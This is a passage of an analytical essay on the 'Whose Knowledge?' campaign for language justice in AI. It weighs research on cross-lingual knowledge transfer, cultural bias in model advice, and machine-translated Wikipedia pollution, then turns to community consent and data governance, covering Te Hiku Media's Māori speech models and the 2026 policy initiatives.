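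This transfer between languages is often unreliable for specific facts, so a small language can't depend on it in place of new text. Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, chose topics that had a Wikipedia article in one language but none in 11 others, and questioned eight models about them in all 12. Even strong models struggled to transfer facts to the other languages, including facts they could produce in the original language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed certain people, places and things from a model's Persian training text and tested whether the model could use in Persian what it had learned about them in English. The model's transfer score was 39.9 per cent, so it could not use most of that knowledge in Persian.

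These results don't contradict the high scores in Hausa and Amharic. The fact that wet things are heavy is implicit in text in every language, whereas a local poet's name may appear in only one. The campaign cares most about knowledge like the poet's name. The barrier between languages also works in both directions, so a fact that exists only in a smaller edition of Wikipedia may be in the model and still not reach somebody who asks in English.

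### Whose knowledge, and whose values?

Global PIQA's locally written questions come closest to measuring whose everyday knowledge a model has. In Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, the best score falls from 92 per cent on the translated questions to 72 per cent on the local ones. The real fall is larger, because the local questions have fewer options and so are easier to guess. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knew about 89 per cent of the translated answers but only 44 per cent of the local ones. Scores in Plateau Malagasy, from Madagascar, show a similar fall.

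But Lingala is not typical. In Hausa and Bengali the best models answered 98 per cent of the local questions correctly, slightly above the 95 per cent that native speakers averaged in informal checks in other languages. The local sets also vary in difficulty, which is probably why the Urhobo score rises instead of falling. And they cover what most people in a community know, so they don't test what only a midwife or a ritual specialist knows, let alone knowledge that a community has never written down.

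Values are harder to test because there are no correct answers to check against. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on behalf of people in ten countries, in seven languages, and scored 840 responses against what people in those countries had told the World Values Survey. On the study's scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the local population. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the population and fitted an old stereotype of the country better than its people's current views. The individualist lean was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles and reversed in those about authority at work.

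Language had no consistent effect. When the researchers switched from English to the local language, Claude's advice became more collectivist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's hardly changed. If the models' values simply came from the text in each language, the advice of all three should have shifted in the same direction.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) raises a more direct doubt. It also found that models lean towards Western values, but models from the United States, Europe and China all did so. AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic, was no closer to Arab values. The paper attributes the lean less to training data than to the test, a ten-question survey in English borrowed from studies of people.

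That objection weakens much earlier work, but it doesn't refute the campaign's claim. AceGPT's developers built it on Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, so a failure to move towards Arab values could equally mean that early training is hard to undo. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* used dilemmas in several languages and still found that responses favoured some values over others. It remains uncertain how much of this lean comes from web text and how much from later training.

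Kerche and colleagues, who include Mark Graham of the STIL report, tested how GPT-4o-mini ranks places by sending it 20.3 million queries between March and May 2025. Each query made the model choose between two places, for instance which country had smarter people or better bread. They asked every question twice, reversing the order of the places, so comparing 197 countries took 38,612 queries per topic. All the high-income countries ranked near the top for "smarter", and most African countries were in the lowest group, with Chad last. France ranked first for bread, while sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low despite having their own baking traditions.

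These rankings don't show how the model normally answers. Its instructions included "You have to pick one", all the prompts were in English, and GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model that much stronger ones have since replaced. When asked an open question about the best country, ChatGPT listed several criteria and candidates, mostly rich Western countries. But forcing a choice is a reasonable way to expose associations that a polite answer would leave out, and these associations follow the pattern that the campaign would predict from the web. The study can't prove that web text caused them, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

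### Language modeling bias

Higher scores may not satisfy critics. Paula Helm and colleagues argue that developers can keep adding languages and still leave a built-in preference for some of them. They call this "language modeling bias", meaning that the technology by design handles some languages less accurately than others, and speakers of the disadvantaged languages have to simplify what they say to fit it. They set aside the shortage of text, which more data would solve.

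One example is the English sentence "My brother is three years younger than me." Hungarian has no common word for a brother of any age, and a leading translation system used *bátyám*, which means an elder brother. The translation therefore described the speaker's elder brother as three years younger. In another case, a system translated from French to Italian by way of English. French and Italian distinguish a female cousin from a male one, but English doesn't, so the woman in the French sentence became a man in the Italian. Large multilingual dictionaries can have the same flaw when they attach every language's words to a list of about 100,000 meanings drawn from English. Several Swahili and Japanese words for cooked and uncooked rice are then given the same meaning.

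These mistakes are easy to repair. A model that takes in the whole English sentence can choose *öcsém*, the Hungarian for a younger brother, and a chatbot doesn't need to translate from French to Italian through English. The argument is stronger about how developers decide whether a model works. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, for example, presents Claude's results on an exam extended from English to 42 languages, with each score given as a percentage of its English score. A score close to 100 per cent in Yoruba means that Claude does nearly as well on the exam in Yoruba as in English, but the exam may not cover what Yoruba speakers would have asked.

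*Global PIQA* shows how this happens even when native speakers do the checking. One draft question depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar. At least 25 of the language varieties use a single verb for both, so the organisers dropped the question everywhere. They also removed two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye set, because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west. Both decisions were sensible, since the questions would have been unfair. But a translated test can keep only what all its languages can express, so it leaves out many of the distinctions that Helm and colleagues want technology to preserve. The locally written questions avoid this problem, but their results are harder to compare between languages.

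### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

There is good evidence for the first step of the feedback loop between Wikipedia and AI, in which bad machine translations fill small editions. Besides the estimates from four African-language editions, MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that a scholar of Hawaiian could not understand about 35 per cent of the words on some pages in that language. That year, Wikipedia's language committee also agreed to close the Greenlandic edition at the request of the edition's administrator, partly because of nonsense from AI tools. Developers very likely train models on such pages, since they use Wikipedia so widely.

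Evidence of harm to the models is much weaker. The best model in Global PIQA correctly answered 99 per cent of the translated questions and 93 per cent of the local ones in Hawaiian, so polluted pages have not stopped models from understanding the language. They may still affect how models write it, because a model that has learned some bad Hawaiian can pick the right answer from a list but may reproduce the bad Hawaiian in an article. M-GATE found that many models barely detect grammatical errors, which suggests that they would be poor at detecting their own.

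Research on synthetic text suggests the same conclusion. The World Bank report describes "model collapse", in which models get worse as they train repeatedly on the output of other models, and notes that keeping human-written text alongside the synthetic text may prevent it. English has a huge amount of human writing to mix in, but Greenlandic has very little. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the machine-translated articles, and ask native speakers to judge what each version writes.

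## What does it ask of developers, and could they do it?

The campaign's demands on AI developers come from the 2023 APC article by Pozo and colleagues and from Sengupta's interviews. The demands overlap, though the article is mostly about data and Sengupta talks mostly about who gets to decide what to build.

In the APC article, Pozo and colleagues ask companies to get a community's consent before creating data in its language, and to give speakers power over what they share and how, so that sharing is safe. They want speakers at the centre of design, and they want technology companies and standards bodies to treat this participation as a fundamental human right. They also call for fairly small datasets that communities govern, and for communities to share in governing the wider language infrastructure instead of having to fit every language into one technological model.

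Sengupta starts earlier, with the choice of product. She told Krainer that developers should design "from the outside in", and gave the example of seatbelts. Engineers tested belts on male dummies, and women had a 71 per cent higher injury rate in crashes. One remedy would be to involve women in designing the belt. Sengupta would rather ask a wide mix of people what safety in a car means, and the result might not be a seatbelt at all. (The usual source of the 71 per cent is a comparison of moderate injuries, which depend on the whole car and not just the belt, but her point doesn't rest on the number.)

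For languages, this means asking what speakers want to do before deciding to build them a chatbot. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Google researchers, also considers what follows if a community needs affordable internet, fonts and typing tools more than the latest chatbot.

The notes to If You Were In Charge list three more of Sengupta's ideas as headings, without defining them: "scaling across, not scaling up", a right to refusal, and knowledge as a commons. Scaling up usually means one company extending one product to more people, so scaling across probably means many groups building their own tools and sharing what they learn. The right to refusal presumably covers a community that won't hand over its recordings as well as one that doesn't want the technology. A commons is a resource that a group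 shares and looks after.

The notes also mention building "sovereign" language models in Bangla, Urdu and Hindi. DAIR's *Sovereign language technologies* describes a similar project for East African languages, with communities at the centre of design and governance. This approach is hard to apply to Hindi, because nobody can plausibly give consent for all of its about 600 million speakers.

Whose Knowledge? followed its own advice when it translated the STIL report. It used human translators who shared its anti-colonial values, to challenge the rapid adoption of machine translation. At the launch, panellists spoke Zapotec, English, Spanish and Bengali, with live interpretation into five languages, and the organisers found that none of the video platforms they tested handled this well. Using human translators is a good way to translate one report, but it does little for a Zapotec speaker who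 needs to read a hospital letter tonight and may have no other option than machine translation.

### From collection to release

The demand for consent would change data collection most. A company's crawler now copies whatever it can reach. Under the campaign's rules, somebody would have to find the community, explain the project and wait for an answer. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026) gives an example of collection without consent. Aidan Pine, a Canadian government researcher, wrote this statement with two language organisations, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project. According to the statement, Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings it had scraped from a provider called Faith Comes By Hearing, apparently against the provider's terms. Meta then released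 the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used.

Informed consent also requires teaching people about AI. Global Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026) reports that Mayan activists from Chiapas, Mexico, who want to decide for themselves whether and how to use AI, took an online class in basic AI literacy before their 2026 workshop.

Licences would have to name the permitted uses, which is harder for a developer than it sounds because training spreads the influence of each recording through millions or billions of numbers inside a model. The only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the recording. Pine asks for consent that continues throughout a project, including its release. A developer that honoured this would need to keep the community's data in a separate model or risk expensive retraining.

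When speakers label data, they often apply categories a company has already written. If they were at the centre of design, they would also write the categories, and could say when one makes no sense in their language.

Speakers would also decide what counts as a good answer in evaluations of a model. Smart and colleagues give five ways to say goodbye in Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola. An automatic test that compares a model's output with a single reference answer could mark four of them wrong. Evaluation by speakers is possible, since the Inter-American Development Bank had speakers judge AI in five languages for its *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages*.

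The last change would let a community stop the release of a finished model. Few companies would like this, since they would already have spent the money developing it.

The campaign's demands don't make it clear when a company has done enough. Neither Pozo and colleagues nor Sengupta specify how many speakers must agree, who may sign for a language, or what counts as a small dataset. The technical literature is only a little more precise. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2024), from IBM Research Brazil and the University of São Paulo, propose a development cycle based on community engagement. Smart and colleagues make twelve recommendations, but they knew of no assessment of a language technology's impact on linguistic rights.

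Pine's statement comes closest to a checklist. Most of its ten questions for companies are requests to describe their processes, which a company could do at length without changing anything. But the statement also requires that community collaborators own the data and models entirely, and that nobody release either in open form without clear consent from a community language authority. A company can clearly fail these requirements, and according to Pine, Meta's release failed both.

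### Three hundred hours of Māori

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has shown that a community can meet most of these demands itself. Five iwi (tribes) own the broadcaster collectively. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. So it set out to build transcription software with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science.

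Te Hiku began with recordings of elders but also needed speech from children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, so it asked the public to read phrases aloud. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku collected the recordings under its Kaitiakitanga licence, which is named after the Māori idea of guardianship and allows use only for the benefit of Māori.

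The resulting models turn spoken Māori into text. Te Hiku has put their accuracy at 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori with English. If those figures count words, the software gets about one word in twelve wrong in Māori and nearly one in five in mixed speech. That accuracy is good enough to make an archive searchable, but a transcript would still need checking before anyone quoted an elder from it.

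RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, says the government is funding Te Hiku's larger language platform, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020, so the grant should last until about 2027. RNZ has also worked with Te Hiku on terms that forbid any reuse of recordings that the parties haven't agreed to, which shows that the campaign's idea of consent can be written into an ordinary contract. MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a government funding page, describes a further project that would use the bilingual transcription to analyse material for climate planning.

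Most language communities have fewer advantages than the Māori one, which has official status for its language, more than 200,000 speakers, a standard spelling and its own radio stations. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports a government grant of NZ$13 million for Papa Reo. A thousand such grants would total NZ$13 billion, although later projects should cost less if they can reuse the methods.

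A speech recognizer is also much easier to build than a chatbot. At 150 words a minute, 300 hours of speech is about 2.7 million words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion word-pieces, roughly 100,000 times as much.

Large companies can meet some of the demands when the task is small. Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (July 2026) reported that Google had worked with Te Taura Whiri, the government's Māori Language Commission, on how its maps pronounce the names of towns and cities. The commission will be the first guardian of the Māori word list behind the new voice, and a wider group may take over later. This goes well beyond what Meta did in Canada. Still, guarding a word list is much less than owning a model, and the commission is a state body, not the iwi whose place names are on the list.

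### Separate datasets and pooled ones

Keeping datasets small and separately governed has a drawback, because large models gain a great deal from pooled data. A model that has learned from hundreds of languages what floods do and how questions work needs much less text to handle one more language. This is probably a large part of why the best commercial models do so well in Hausa and Amharic. A community that keeps its data apart may end up with a weaker model than a company could have built by adding the same data to its other training data.

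One reply is for developers to fine-tune a model that others have already trained on a large pool of data, which means training it a little more on a small dataset. Tanner and Kerry (2025), in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?*, recommend fine-tuned small models for Indigenous communities because these models need less data and computing power. The community can keep its recordings and the finished model to itself.

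The Chilean AI centre CENIA has done something similar for translation. Internet Society's *From Rapa Nui to South America* describes how CENIA extended an open translation engine to Rapa Nui and Mapudungun and worked with communities on the result. The engine now supports 204 languages.

This is a strong reply for speech and translation, where a narrow tool is useful and local data can correct most of the starting model's faults. It is weaker for a chatbot, because the starting model retains what it learned from the web, and a small dataset may not change it much. The approach also raises an ethical problem, since the starting model may have been trained on text or speech that its developer took from other communities without asking. A community that carefully consented to the use of its own data would then be relying on data taken from others without their consent.

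A second reply is that projects could pool their data by agreement. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a network of African language researchers, argues in *Linguistic Diversity* (2026) that no single organisation can handle all of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. She wants existing projects to share resources instead of starting again. This would recover part of the benefit of pooling without giving up consent, but it would be slow, and the pool would be small compared with the companies' own. Google alone is paying for more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India, 500 times what Te Hiku collected in its ten days.

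### Open licences and the right to refuse

A right of refusal can conflict with a knowledge commons, as it does on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence, CC BY-SA, lets anyone copy and change the text, even for profit, provided they credit it and share their version on the same terms. The people who wrote an article can't later forbid a particular use. Lawyers still dispute which of these conditions apply to training a model, but a community that puts its knowledge on Wikipedia has in practice given up most of its power to refuse. Whose Knowledge? encourages communities to do this, and puts photographs of its own events under the same licence.

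Reuse of this kind is already routine. Volunteers record sentences for Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, and the Mozilla Foundation says that for some languages those sentences came from Wikipedia. Many people would welcome that use. But Pine warns that a company can take data without proper consent, and an open licence then lets everyone else reuse it. Smart and colleagues similarly distinguish open-source data from community-owned data.

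The best answer is that a commons doesn't have to be open to everyone. Villagers who share a pasture usually have rules about who may graze it. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* uses "commons" this way, to mean shared rules by which a community decides who may use its data and how. The Kaitiakitanga licence fits this definition well. This definition resolves the conflict in theory, but only because it no longer describes Wikipedia.

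Communities can publish some of their material openly and restrict the rest. Mishkwish wanted everyone to read a corrected account of the Gold Rush, so an open licence suited him. A community may feel differently about a healing ritual or the voice of a dead relative. Pine advises communities to consider restricting public access to some or all of their language data, and to protect what they put online against scraping. Dividing material this way would settle most cases, as long as people understand before they publish that an open licence is hard to undo.

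Whose Knowledge? doesn't settle who may refuse to have a language recorded. Chair describes younger people who want to record their language because it connects them to their families, and elders who answer "absolutely not". She says she doesn't have the answer, and asks who owns a language. She advises involving state-recognised language councils, seeking agreement in whatever way the community accepts, and respecting a refusal. But she also reports that patriarchal norms can keep women out of data collection, and that in some places the chief or village headman signs off on a project. If such leaders hold the right to refuse, they could silence the people Whose Knowledge? wants to hear from. Soundararajan's account of upper castes guarding knowledge from Dalits illustrates this danger.

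### How far the demands have reached policy

Similar demands were common at international meetings in 2026, though mostly without binding force. On 22 September, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a governance research centre, convened Indigenous leaders, companies and others in New York. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the participants discussed data commons and called for Indigenous peoples to have decision-making power from the earliest stages of design. It adds that the meeting created no binding framework, and that a technology company took part alongside the communities that should be setting the terms.

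The same three organisations launched the New Commons Incubator, in which The GovLab will give five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of training and mentoring. It ends with a showcase where teams present their proposals to possible funders. This is useful, but it is far less support than the multi-year grant behind Papa Reo.

Governments also discussed AI at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and two contributions to it dealt directly with language. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Cornell Global AI Initiative asked for open-source models and datasets in particular languages, shared collections of evaluation tools, and more money for regional researchers, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity*. The Masakhane hub's proposals, in Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*,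 include local ownership, a share of the benefits, and a rule against using data for purposes people haven't consented to. A fully open licence can't enforce that last rule, so governments that wanted to adopt both sets of proposals would have to decide which data to leave open.

Meanwhile, the companies are going ahead with data collection. In September the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in underrepresented languages and reach more than 3 billion people in five years. Its chief executive said the partners were still working out how to govern it, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). Pozo and colleagues would want this settled before anyone collected data.

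There is little sign that Whose Knowledge? shaped any of these proposals. The title of AIthropology Lab's article matches the campaign's name, but the article doesn't credit the campaign. The documented influence is smaller. A Latinoamérica21 commentary on AI and Indigenous knowledge cites the campaign's estimate that only 500 languages are online. At the Mozilla Foundation, a reviewer of the STIL report applied its criticisms to Common Voice and wrote that consent, resources and genuine autonomy should be standard. Mozilla Data Collective, a Mozilla subsidiary, now helps communities share datasets on their own terms. This is close to what the reviewer wanted, but any link between the two is a guess.
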